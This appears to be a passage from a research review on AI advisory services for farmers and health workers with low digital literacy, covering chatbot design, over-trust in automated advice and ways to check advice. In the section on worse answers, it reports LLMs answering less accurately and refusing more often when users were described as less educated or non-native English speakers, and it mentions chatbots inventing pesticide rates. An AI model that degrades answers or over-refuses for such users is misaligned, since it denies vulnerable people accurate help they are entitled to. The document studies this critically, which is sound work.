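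The reason is uncertain. An early version of the paper suggested that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. A later version found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. If so, asking the right question is not enough, because an assistant that lists five ideas leaves the user to judge which one suits her business, and an owner who is already struggling may be the least able to do that. However, owners whose businesses perform poorly do not necessarily have low literacy, and all the owners had to be able to use WhatsApp.

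### A chatbot compared with a dashboard

An assistant can also get data from sensors, so the user does not have to supply it. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a system that combines soil sensor readings with a weather forecast and sends advice on WhatsApp. One message told a farmer that the field needed water by the next evening because soil moisture had dropped to 30%, which was too low for cotton, and no rain was likely for five days.

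At each site, people spent 15 days without the system, 15 days with a dashboard of charts and 15 days with the chatbot. They used the dashboard occasionally and had mostly stopped by its second week, but they used the chatbot almost every day. Everyone had the dashboard first, so they may have used the chatbot more because they had become used to the project. The chatbot could also send alerts without being asked, which would prompt people to use it. Frequent use also does not show that people irrigated better.

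Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, ran a more careful comparison, though with very different people. They assigned each of 134 managers in industrial companies to either a chatbot or a dashboard, both with the same factory data. Each manager did three tasks, from easy to hard. The table gives the average accuracy of their decisions, as a percentage of the maximum score.

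| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 93 | 86 |
| Medium task | 87 | 83 |
| Hard task | 47 | 50 |
| All tasks | 76 | 73 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbot had a clear advantage only on the easy task. Managers also found it less tiring to use, but this benefit shrank as the tasks got harder. A plausible reason is that a dashboard keeps all the figures in view, while someone comparing several figures in a chat has to scroll back or remember them, and a phone caller cannot scroll back.

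The researchers also expected the chatbot to help most where data literacy (the ability to understand and use data) was low. It raised accuracy by 12 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 22) among managers who rated their own data literacy lowest, and made no reliable difference among the others. But the planned comparison of the chatbot's advantage in the lowest and highest groups was not significant (p = 0.106). The result justifies a larger study but does not prove that chatbots help people who cannot interpret data.

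Applying the result to farmers with little schooling would be risky. The "low" group included anyone who rated themselves 5 or below on a scale from 1 to 7, and 78% of the managers had a university degree. Of the 234 people who entered the main study, 100 dropped out or were excluded, including 24 who failed comprehension or attention checks, so the people who had the most trouble may be missing from the results. Each task also told the managers what to find out, whereas a farmer looking at yellow leaves gets no such instructions.

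### Worse answers for some users

An assistant can also give worse answers because of what users reveal about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Three LLMs of the time answered the same questions less accurately when the description was of someone with less education or weaker English. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, refused about 11% of questions when the description was of a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no description.

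All three models are now out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful because it is easy to repeat. A developer can send a new model the same question in standard Hindi, in a village dialect and with spelling mistakes, and check whether the dose in the answer changes. Users rarely state their level of schooling, so varying the wording is a more realistic test than describing it in the prompt.

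An assistant giving personal advice needs to know that a farmer reads with difficulty so it can use shorter sentences, but it should not give her less accurate content as a result. One way to prevent this is to work out the recommendation without any information about her education, and then adapt only the wording.

### How an assistant should behave

The failures found in these experiments suggest several rules for talking to people with low digital literacy, though none of the experiments tested a complete set.

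Some assistants are designed to ask farmers for missing information before answering. Farm Vaidya's developers found that their agent skipped essential questions and sometimes gave incomplete answers or wrong doses, so they rewrote its instructions to make it ask follow-up questions, as a trained agronomist does. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a Hindi and English assistant that establishes what the farmer wants and the relevant circumstances before it searches for an answer.

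Each extra question lengthens the call, though, and each reply is another chance to mishear something. At 5 to 8 seconds of silence per question, two questions add 10 to 16 seconds. The assistant should therefore ask only when the reply could change the recommendation. If a farmer wants to know how much urea to put on her cotton, the assistant should ask whether she has already applied some, but it may not need to ask which variety she grows. For a costly treatment, it should ask what she can spend. It can store facts that rarely change, such as her district, so that she gives them only once.

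**The assistant could repeat the question back** before giving a dose: "You want to know about aphids on cotton. Is that right?" Reading out the transcript would have caught the mushroom error but not the paddy error, which came from translating a correct transcript. The assistant should instead translate the English question the LLM received back into the farmer's language. Even this can fail if the wrong meaning comes back as a similar-sounding word, as might happen with "dhaan" and "dhan". On a smartphone, a picture of a rice plant would make the meaning clear.

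**An assistant should give one action first**, as a recorded message should, because people in the medical experiment struggled to pick the right suggestion from several. The Kissan-Dost message put the soil reading first and the instruction last. "Water your cotton by tomorrow evening" would be a better opening. If there is a real alternative, the assistant can offer it after the farmer says the first action is impossible or too expensive.

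**Assistants should use local units.** Most cotton farmers in the soil health card study did not know what a hectare was, and an assistant that repeats an official manual will have the same problem as the card. If the manual recommends 2 millilitres of pesticide per litre of water, a farmer with a 15-litre sprayer needs 30 millilitres per tank, and her neighbour with a 20-litre sprayer needs 40. The assistant should ask how big her tank is and tell her only the amount per tank. Ordinary software should do the multiplication because it will get the same result every time. Units of land need similar care because the size of a bigha varies across India.

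**The assistant should admit when it does not know.** If the search finds nothing about a farmer's crop, the assistant should tell her so and pass the question to a human expert, rather than let the LLM make up a plausible answer. If it has the right document but needs a fact she cannot supply, it can tell her how to find out, for example by looking under the leaves. Developers have to decide how cautious to make the assistant, because one that declines too often is useless, and refusals in the 2024 experiment were most common for people with little education. A service should therefore record how often its assistant declines to answer speakers of each language and dialect, and have agronomists check whether those questions were really unanswerable.

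## Over-trust in automated advice

Even a carefully designed assistant will sometimes give wrong advice, and the harm depends on whether the user follows it. Over-trust means following wrong advice because one believes it more than its accuracy warrants, so researchers cannot measure it with only a trust questionnaire or only a record of what people did.

### How to recognise over-trust

High trust may be reasonable. A farmer who always follows a service that is right 99 times in 100 will seldom go wrong. How much people say they trust a source can also be a poor predictor of how closely they follow it. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) compared how people in Singapore responded to fact-check labels from the government, news outlets and AI. Participants reported trusting the government most and AI least, but they followed the AI labels most closely. The average adherence score was 0.68 for AI,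 0.61 for news outlets and 0.58 for the government.

People also follow wrong advice for reasons that have little to do with trust. A health worker may follow an app's advice even though she thinks it is mistaken, because her supervisor checks whether she does. A farmer may doubt a recommendation but have nobody else to ask, or the only shop nearby may stock no pesticide except the recommended one. Making them more sceptical would not change what they do, because they already doubt the advice.

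To separate these cases, a researcher can ask each person to make a decision before seeing the advice and again afterwards. If a person changes a right decision to a wrong one, although she was free to ignore the advice, over-trust is a likely explanation, but she may also have had good reason to follow the advice. If the service is right 85% of the time and her own guesses are right 60% of the time, it is sensible for her to follow the service whenever she has no particular reason to doubt it, even though this will sometimes lead her to a wrong decision. The signs of over-trust are that she thinks the service is almost never wrong, or that she follows it even when she has good evidence against its advice.

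### Why less trust is not the aim

Suppose that a service gives 100 recommendations, 85 of which are right, and that rejecting one always means doing the opposite. The table compares three users.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 71 |
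| Rejects selectively | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 90 |

The user who rejects advice at random avoids three errors but loses the benefit of 17 good recommendations. A general warning that AI makes mistakes could have this effect if it makes people more suspicious but no better at telling which advice is wrong. The selective user rejects 15 recommendations instead of 20 and makes 19 more right decisions than the random user, because most of the advice she rejects is wrong. She shows appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

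Real decisions usually have more than two options. A farmer who rightly rejects advice to apply 60 kilograms of fertiliser still has to find the correct dose, and she might apply 90 when she needs 40. The selective user makes 80 right decisions by following good advice, so she does better than the user who follows all advice only if she also finds the right action in more than five of the ten cases where she rejects bad advice.

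### Does hiding the data cause over-trust?

Interfaces that show only a recommendation may cause over-trust because they hide the evidence users need to notice that the recommendation is wrong. Without that evidence, they would follow wrong advice as well as right advice.

To question an AI tool's advice, a farmer needs some evidence, if only a sense that the advice is odd. She also has to think that an error is possible. In *Two forms of critical AI literacy*, Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) argue that a basic understanding of how AI tools work and where they fail helps farmers to question them. A farmer who believes that an app cannot be wrong may blame the seed if her crop wilts after she follows the app's advice.

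The interface removes only some of the evidence, because users have other sources. The farmer who asked about mushrooms could tell that an answer about mosquitoes was wrong. Farmers in Odisha objected when their soil health cards recommended almost twice their usual amount of urea. When health workers first tried the CRADLE blood pressure monitor, they gave no further treatment to seven women with a red light because the women looked well. They may well have been wrong about some of these women, but they were clearly not following the light without question.

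Users cannot detect every kind of error in advice from what they see and hear around them. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and a farmer cannot see that her soil is acidic. Her neighbours are little help if they all received the same advice. A poor harvest comes too late to change this year's decision, and she may not be able to tell whether the advice or the weather caused it.

The argument also assumes that the user could have used the data, which is often not the case. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of communication training for Indian community health workers, reports earlier research in which these workers widely misread even simple visual explanations of an AI diagnosis. Few of the Karnataka coffee growers could interpret a percentage forecast correctly, so showing them the percentage would seldom help them question a wrong forecast on their own. It might also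 make the forecast look more scientific to those who could not interpret it.

Hiding data can also make people trust advice too little. In LeClerc's road-salting game, students who got advice without a probability lost money because they did not follow it enough.

An interface that hides data from the user also hides it from anyone who helps her. A farmer who cannot interpret a sensor reading of 40 kilopascals could show it to a nephew or an extension worker who can. If her phone shows only "no need to irrigate", neither of them can tell from the message whether the sensor is broken.

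The argument is therefore strongest where the user or a helper could have understood the data and where an error has no other early signs. How much over-trust hidden data causes in practice is unknown, because none of the field trials of lights, forecasts and voice messages compared how many people followed the same wrong advice in similar groups with and without the data.

### Acceptance of AI in India

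Much research on how people respond to AI comes from places where people are sceptical of it, but a 2022 study examined India, using 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people. In the survey, 79.2% of respondents indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers use the term "AI authority" for when people regard AI as entitled to influence what they do, without adequate evidence of what it can do. They found that this went with attitudes of faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude.

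Self-blame may be the most important of these for someone with little practice on phones. In the coffee study's model, trust falls when a farmer counts an error against the service. A woman who gets a useless answer from a voice assistant and blames how she spoke will not count the error against the service, so her trust could survive many errors. Coffee farmers became less likely to answer after a false alarm, perhaps because they could not blame themselves for a dry day.

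The 79.2% does not measure over-trust, because accepting AI decisions is reasonable if they are accurate, and the survey did not test whether people would accept a particular wrong decision. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and many Indians have since seen an AI model make a mistake.

In *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, a group closer to the users of simple interfaces. The workers had basic medical training and knew very little about AI. Before a 40-minute phone interview, each watched a short video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. Thirteen saw a version in which the mother distrusts the app, and eight saw one in which she welcomes it. The researchers made two versions because they worried that an entirely positive story would lead people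 just to praise the app.

Although the video mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes, the health workers still considered it trustworthy and often assumed it knew more than they did. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, quotes one of them: "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy."

But they also expected to notice when the app was wrong. Twelve said they would then check again with the app, and Okolo and colleagues report that the usual plan was to repeat the scan until the app gave the diagnosis they believed was correct. ICTworks treats this as a sign of almost unconditional trust. That seems only partly right, because a worker who keeps scanning until the app's diagnosis matches hers is relying on her own judgement and mistakenly thinks the repeated scans confirm it.

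Suppose a baby has pneumonia, the health worker thinks it is only a cold, and each scan with the app has an independent 20% chance of missing the disease. If she scans up to five times and stops as soon as a result matches her diagnosis, she has a 67% chance of getting the wrong answer she expects. If she accepted the first scan, that chance would be only 20%. If instead the app always misses pneumonia in babies like this one, perhaps because the room is dark, repeating the scan will never reveal the error.

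The interviews can help designers understand how these workers thought about checking an AI tool, but not how often they would follow a wrong diagnosis. Nobody in the study used the app, and the researchers observed no treatment decisions.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when medical advice is inaccurate. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors rated each AI answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

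They then ran three online experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant saw ten questions, each with one answer from either a doctor or the AI. In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer. They were right about half the time, which is about what chance would give, and they felt about as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without being told who had written them.

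| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only 8 points fewer than the high-accuracy ones. They were about equally willing to follow either kind of advice, and the differences in willingness could be due to chance (p = 0.094). These participants could read the whole answer, but most of them probably lacked the medical knowledge to judge it.

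The "low accuracy" category included answers that one doctor rated "yes" and three rated "maybe", so not all of its answers were clearly wrong. The raters also seem to have known that AI had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. Doctors who knew the source gave the AI much lower marks, but six other doctors who rated the AI and HealthTap answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy. It is therefore unfair to blame the participants for trusting the AI about as much as they trusted doctors.

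The participants were also only imagining being the patient, and most were between 18 and 49 years old. The experiment is good evidence that people without medical training struggle to recognise weak answers, but much weaker evidence about how many would act on a dangerous one, or about people who rarely use the internet.

### Wording, labels and voices

Clear wording may make wrong advice more convincing. Participants found even the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were full of typing errors. The answers did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, so the advantage may have come from tidier sentences or a more direct reply. But the AI and the doctors also gave different advice, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of wording. Researchers could test that effect by giving people the same wrong dose in smooth and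 clumsy language.

In the third experiment, 100 participants were each told, sometimes falsely, that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels generally had little effect. Participants found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when labelled "doctor" than when labelled "AI" (p = 0.013), but the label made no detectable difference for low-accuracy answers (p = 0.49). With about 33 people per label, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

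A more recent experiment, *Label Over Logic?* (2026), tested how such labels affect people's judgements of faulty arguments. Trust was higher when the label named a human source than when it named AI (p < 0.001). A label describing a human with AI assistance also earned more trust than AI alone (p = 0.003), but one describing AI with human assistance did not (p = 0.847). About a third of the people who saw this last label failed a check on whether they had taken it in, so the wording may have confused them.

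The participants knew a lot about computers and AI, and they reacted in the opposite way from the Uttar Pradesh health worker who trusted the app because it was a machine. A label such as "advice from AI" could therefore reduce trust in one group and raise it in another. Designers need to test the label with the people who will use the service.

Official branding probably matters too. It may help explain why the Gujarat farmers trusted soil health cards they could not understand. But every farmer in that study saw an official card, so the study cannot show how much of the trust came from the government's name.

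Showing sources can also lead people to over-trust advice. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in India and the United States, found that people often assume a chatbot has read and understood the pages it links to, so they largely expect its answer to match them. A farmer who hears that the advice comes from an agricultural university may trust it more, even if the assistant has misquoted the university's manual.

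There is less evidence about synthetic voices. PxD's trial with coffee farmers measured how long they listened to one, but not whether the voice made them more likely to follow a mistaken recommendation.

### American farmers who use AI without trusting it

*Mapping Farm Adoption and Attitudes Toward AI*, a 2026 survey of American farmers and ranchers by the marketing firm MorganMyers and the research company Ag Access, found much less trust than the studies in India. Iowa Capital Dispatch's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports that 24% of producers "fully or somewhat" trust AI's farming recommendations. Sharma and Dhull describe the survey as showing that only about a quarter of producers trust the recommendations without cross-checking them, but neither the Dispatch article nor MorganMyers' news release mentions cross-checking in connection with the figure.

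The difference matters because a farmer can trust a tool somewhat and still check its advice, or distrust it and never check. Sharma and Dhull also report that most regular users compare AI advice with other sources. Some had seen chatbots invent pesticide rates, misidentify weeds or recommend planting dates that ignored the risk of frost, according to the report, which would give them good reason for doubt.

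The survey covered only 166 producers, so the 24% represents about 40 people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 31%. The two accounts also seem to give different figures for weekly AI use. Iowa Capital Dispatch reports 48% of respondents, while the news release reports that 75% have used AI and that nearly half of those use it weekly, which would be about 36% of respondents. With either figure, at least one respondent in eight uses AI weekly without trusting its farming recommendations even somewhat. Many may use it for tasks where mistakes do little harm, since personal research and drafting was the most common use.

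Many of these producers can also compare the advice with years of records and can afford an agronomist, which could make them more sceptical than most users of simple interfaces. A smallholder with one field and no adviser has less to compare it with.

The survey does not show whether the scepticism was justified. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a farm management competition in which an AI system made the decisions for one entry and experienced producers managed similar plots. The AI entry ranked in the top third and had significantly higher yields than the average producer. At least some of the producers ranked below it would probably have harvested more by following its advice, although those ranked above it did better with their own judgement. One competition is limited evidence, and higher yields do not always mean higher profits, but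 the result illustrates how producers can lose yield by trusting automated advice too little. The university also notes that many producers prefer human experts even when automated tools give accurate recommendations.

### What researchers have not measured

Hardly any of this evidence comes from people with low digital literacy making real decisions. The medical and labelling experiments recruited people who could complete an online survey, and the American producers run commercial farms. The Uttar Pradesh health workers are the closest to the intended users, but they discussed an imaginary app. To measure over-trust directly, researchers would have to give the intended users both right and wrong advice and record which they followed.

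Researchers cannot give a harmful dose to a real patient. They could use invented cases, as the medical experiments did, but read them aloud and take spoken answers. They could also record a real service's advice, have experts identify the errors later, and find out what users did in those cases.

A trial in Nigeria may provide some of this evidence. The global health organisation PATH is running it with Viamo, a company that provides phone-based information services. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a toll-free line that community health workers in Kano and Oyo states can call from a basic phone to ask an AI model medical questions and hear its answers. According to PATH's *CHEWA*, the trial will evaluate the hotline's effects on health workers' decisions and on patient safety. Both could improve on average even if health workers trusted the hotline too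 much, so the researchers would need to look separately at the cases in which it was wrong.

### Who bears the loss

A farmer who follows wrong advice usually bears the loss herself. She has bought the seed and fertiliser, and her family has less to eat or sell if the crop fails. The provider of a free service may lose a user, and may not learn about the failure if it measures only calls and user satisfaction. In health care the patient suffers the harm, and the community health worker who relied on the tool may have to face the family. Sharma and Dhull describe legal liability for wrong AI advice as unresolved, and note that few studies specify who should be responsible when it causes a financial loss.

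The size of the loss also affects how much trust makes sense. The 100-recommendation example counts all mistakes equally. Suppose instead that following a wrong recommendation costs a farmer 5,000 rupees in lost crops, while rejecting a right one costs her only 500 rupees in missed income.

| | Cost of following wrong advice | Cost of rejecting right advice | Total cost (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
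| Follows everything | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| Rejects one in five at random | 60,000 | 8,500 | 68,500 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 42,500 | 42,500 |
| Rejects selectively | 25,000 | 2,500 | 27,500 |

The selective user still does best, but following every recommendation is now the worst choice, even though the service is right 85% of the time. A farmer who cannot tell good advice from bad should ignore the service once a wrong recommendation costs her more than about 5.7 times as much as a missed good one. A provider that looks only at accuracy might think she trusts the service too little. For a cheap change such as sowing a few days later, where the two mistakes cost about the same, she would do better to follow the same service every time.

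## Ways to check advice without reading data

A farmer can sometimes tell good advice from bad without interpreting data. A service can help by telling her what to look for in her field, asking what she thinks before giving advice, declining questions it cannot answer, or involving someone who knows more.

### Reasons that a user can check

A farmer who is told to spray her coffee because it has leaf rust cannot judge that reason. If she is also told that the underside of the leaf should have orange powder, she knows where to look. If she finds no powder, she has grounds to doubt the advice before paying for fungicide.

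People often accept a reason without examining it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose to do this by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of catching a mistake. They tested this on Americans recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

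In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the drawn route. Giving the same route as written directions ("left, up, right") did not help in mazes of any size, probably because following the directions was almost as much work as solving the maze.

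When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. The team later repeated the large-maze comparison with 114 new participants and again found that the drawn route reduced over-trust. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

A farmer has far more than 50 cents at stake, so she may be more willing to check the advice. But a long spoken explanation has the same drawback as the written directions, because she has to remember the words and match them to what she sees. A single obvious sign to look for is more like the blue line.

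Every wrong suggestion in the mazes had a visible flaw, but wrong advice about a real field may not. Suppose a service wrongly diagnoses rust and tells the farmer to look for yellow spots. Several diseases cause yellow spots, so she finds them and becomes more confident in the wrong advice. A useful sign is common when the advice is right and rare when it is wrong. An agronomist should choose one for each disease in advance, because an AI model that comes up with a sign during the call may pick a poor one.

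Easy checks may also achieve little if nobody else does them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports a computer simulation in which making checks easier did not by itself reduce the harm from over-trust, because simulated users still copied others who had not checked. Making the checks visible to others did reduce it. A service could test this with real people by asking a farmers' group to examine a leaf together.

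Some evidence suggests that people with little schooling want reasons as well as instructions. In *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan*, Sohail, Hassan and colleagues (2025) worked with 41 low-income adults on ways to recognise false stories online. The ten who joined design workshops strongly preferred a clear verdict with a reason to a bare "This is fake", and they wanted to be able to hear it. One said the reason would help them spot the same trick next time, much as farmers with coloured soil sensors learned from the lights. In interviews, people described checking a story against television news as the ideal, but one said this took 15 to 20 minutes and they rarely did it, which fits the maze results. The team then tested a prototype app with 15 people, who liked it, but did not measure whether they got better at spotting false stories.

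In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) played 140 older Americans recordings of a voice assistant explaining its reminders and emergency alerts to a fictional user. Some explanations cited current sensor data, such as a full rubbish bin, and others cited something the user had told the assistant earlier. In emergencies, participants rated the sensor explanations higher on six of seven measures, including trust. For routine reminders, the ratings did not detectably differ.

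A user can check a claim that a bin is full by looking at the bin, which may be part of why people like such reasons. But every version tested in the study included an explanation, and the study did not test whether people would notice a false alert. Participants also trusted a polite assistant more than a blunt one that gave the same facts, so their trust did not depend only on the evidence.

A user can also understand a reason without being able to check it. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026) found that people who knew little about laptops considered a chatbot's advice more helpful when it explained what each component does. A beginner who learns that memory helps a laptop run several programs at once still cannot tell whether she needs 8 gigabytes or 16.

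Users can sometimes learn about an AI tool by experimenting with it. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes "explorable" explanations that Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues designed to help Indian community health workers compare what they expected an AI tool to do with what it did. For example, a health worker might enter a faster breathing rate for a baby and see whether the diagnosis changes to pneumonia. Ramjee and colleagues credit this approach with reducing over-trust but give no figures. It may suit these workers better than the simple visual explanations that, according to *We Are Tired of Explaining*, they widely misread. However, experimenting takes time, and a tool that responds sensibly to breathing rates can still be wrong about a particular baby.

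Some advice, such as a forecast of next week's rain, cannot be checked by eye. Visual checks also exclude people with poor sight and anyone who takes the call far from the field.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

A farmer who has just heard that her coffee has rust may mistake other damage for rust. To avoid this, the service could ask her before giving its diagnosis, "What do you think is damaging your coffee? Press 1 for insects, 2 for disease, or 3 if you are not sure." If her answer differs from the diagnosis, that is a reason to check both again.

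*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs online with 199 Americans. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. The three designs did not differ detectably, so the table combines them under "extra step". The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

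| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra step reduced over-trust, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. It also did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with the extra step and 72% without it. The extra step may have led people to reject some good advice along with the bad.

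The benefit also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding thinking. On questions where the AI was wrong, the extra step helped both groups choose the right ingredient to remove. On the whole task, which included finding the best replacement, those who enjoy such thinking improved from 2% to 11% on these questions. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

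People also tended to like a design less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong. A farmer who dislikes the extra question can hang up, so a service should probably ask it only for expensive or dangerous decisions.

Only one participant who reported their education had less than a high-school education, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about people with little schooling. The question might feel like a test to them. A "not sure" option makes it less intimidating, but anyone who picks it has not committed to an answer and may follow the advice as readily as before. Others may cling to a wrong first answer, like the health workers in Uttar Pradesh who planned to repeat a scan until the result matched their own view. If the farmer's answer differs from the service's, a visible sign would help settle which is right.

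### Passing the question to a person

ASHABot is a WhatsApp assistant for community health workers in Rajasthan, India. It answers in Hindi, by text or voice, using GPT-4 and documents that doctors have checked. If it finds no answer there, it tells the health worker so and sends her question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers. Once at least three have given a relevant answer, the software sends her the most common one. Doctors approve anything the team adds to the documents as a result.

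Ramjee and colleagues tested ASHABot for 107 days in 2024 with 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives. The health workers sent 1,612 clinical questions, and ASHABot forwarded 264 of them (16%). Only 19 of those received an agreed answer, after an average of about 59 hours. By then, the health workers had usually found the answer elsewhere.

The nurse-midwives ignored nearly four in five requests to answer a question. They were not paid for the work, and some thought the questions too basic. Others stayed silent to avoid leaving a record of what they did not know. Some questions also lacked necessary details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the system gave the nurse-midwives no way to ask. Questions got 2.3 answers on average, fewer than the three the system required.

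Accepting a single answer would have been faster but riskier, and even individual nurse-midwives took 31 hours on average to reply. Paying somebody to be on duty might work better. The 264 questions averaged about two and a half a day, which one nurse could probably handle. But 1,000 health workers asking at the same rate would send more than 120 a day, so a large service would need a team.

An assistant that declines a question can still be useful if the user has someone else to ask. One health worker, worried that she had given infants too much iron syrup, got no answer from ASHABot and asked a more senior health officer, who reassured her. A farmer without an adviser may have nobody to ask. If the question is urgent, the assistant should give the farmer a phone number that somebody answers and explain what to do in the meantime.

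When an assistant declines some questions, people can also come to trust its other answers more. The health workers took ASHABot's "I don't know" responses as a sign that its other answers were accurate, and they gradually checked those answers less often. Many had begun by asking it questions they could already answer. This is a sensible test that requires no data, but it covers only familiar topics, where an assistant may perform best.

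In a pilot, field staff marked 9 of ASHABot's 299 answers as inaccurate. At that rate, it would have given about 40 wrong answers to the 1,348 clinical questions it answered itself during the trial. Yet only one of the 18 health workers interviewed reported any answer that conflicted with what she knew. She described two, and Ramjee and colleagues judge that ASHABot was right both times. The team had improved the system after the pilot, so there may have been fewer than 40 errors, but some probably went unnoticed.

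### Intermediaries

An intermediary can sometimes recover information that the software has lost. When ASHABot transcribed *vajan* (weight) as *bhajan* (a devotional song), nurse-midwives listened to the original recording and answered the right question. Advisory services could similarly send intermediaries the sensor readings behind a recommendation.

Intermediaries also make mistakes. One health worker believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, but ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who agreed with her, and she rejected ASHABot's answer, which Ramjee and colleagues consider correct.

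Suppose a service gives a farmer 100 recommendations, 15 of them wrong, and a helper reviews them all. If she corrects nine of the wrong ones but overrules nine of the right ones, the farmer still ends up with 15 wrong recommendations. A helper therefore makes the advice safer only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, or more serious ones.

Busy intermediaries may also pass on only part of the advice. One health worker asked ASHABot about low haemoglobin and got a list of suitable foods. She said her nurse-midwife would give only the target level and tell her to use the medicine. Other questions never reach an intermediary, because health workers who had been scolded for not knowing basic facts were reluctant to ask. It can be even harder to ask a relative about contraception or violence at home.

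In Pakistan, people who doubted a story asked elders, educated relatives or religious leaders about it. But Sohail and colleagues found that these trusted contacts were also a major source of false stories, which people accepted from them without scrutiny.

An intermediary who trusts a tool too much can spread its errors to many people. One health worker played an answer from ASHABot aloud to 16 or 17 colleagues. She also showed an answer to two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile. It said that the injection does not cause infertility and that any irregular periods would be temporary, and both women came for the injection the next morning. If the answer had been wrong, they would have had little chance of finding out, because the health worker's opinion came from the same source as the answer on her phone.

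An intermediary who spots an error may still fail to correct it. Health workers said that if ASHABot and their nurse-midwife disagreed, they were more inclined to believe ASHABot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues include extension officers among those who need a basic understanding of AI tools. Services should also tell users directly that the adviser may overrule the tool.

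### One message in two versions

Suppose a coffee farmer reports spots on her plants' leaves, and the service identifies the likely cause as leaf rust, a fungal disease that produces orange powder on the underside of leaves. The service could send her either of these recorded messages.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Order only | "Spray your coffee with copper fungicide for leaf rust tomorrow morning." |
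| Order with a check | "Turn over a spotted coffee leaf. If you see orange powder, spray copper fungicide for leaf rust tomorrow morning. If you see none, do not spray, and call this number to talk to an adviser." |

Spoken at 130 words a minute, the order takes about 5 seconds and the version with the check takes about 16. The longer message includes a request to call back because the farmer will probably have hung up by the time she reaches her plants. It leaves out the dose, which the service can send separately once it knows the size of her sprayer. If she has trouble seeing the colour, she can rub the leaf and feel for powder on her finger.

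Suppose 100 farmers get the message and 80 of them have rust on their crops. If all 100 spray without checking, 20 do so unnecessarily. Now suppose they check first, and nine in ten farmers with rust find the powder, while one in ten of the others mistakes something else for it.

| | Spray | Call an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 80 farmers with rust | 72 | 8 |
| 20 farmers without rust | 2 | 18 |

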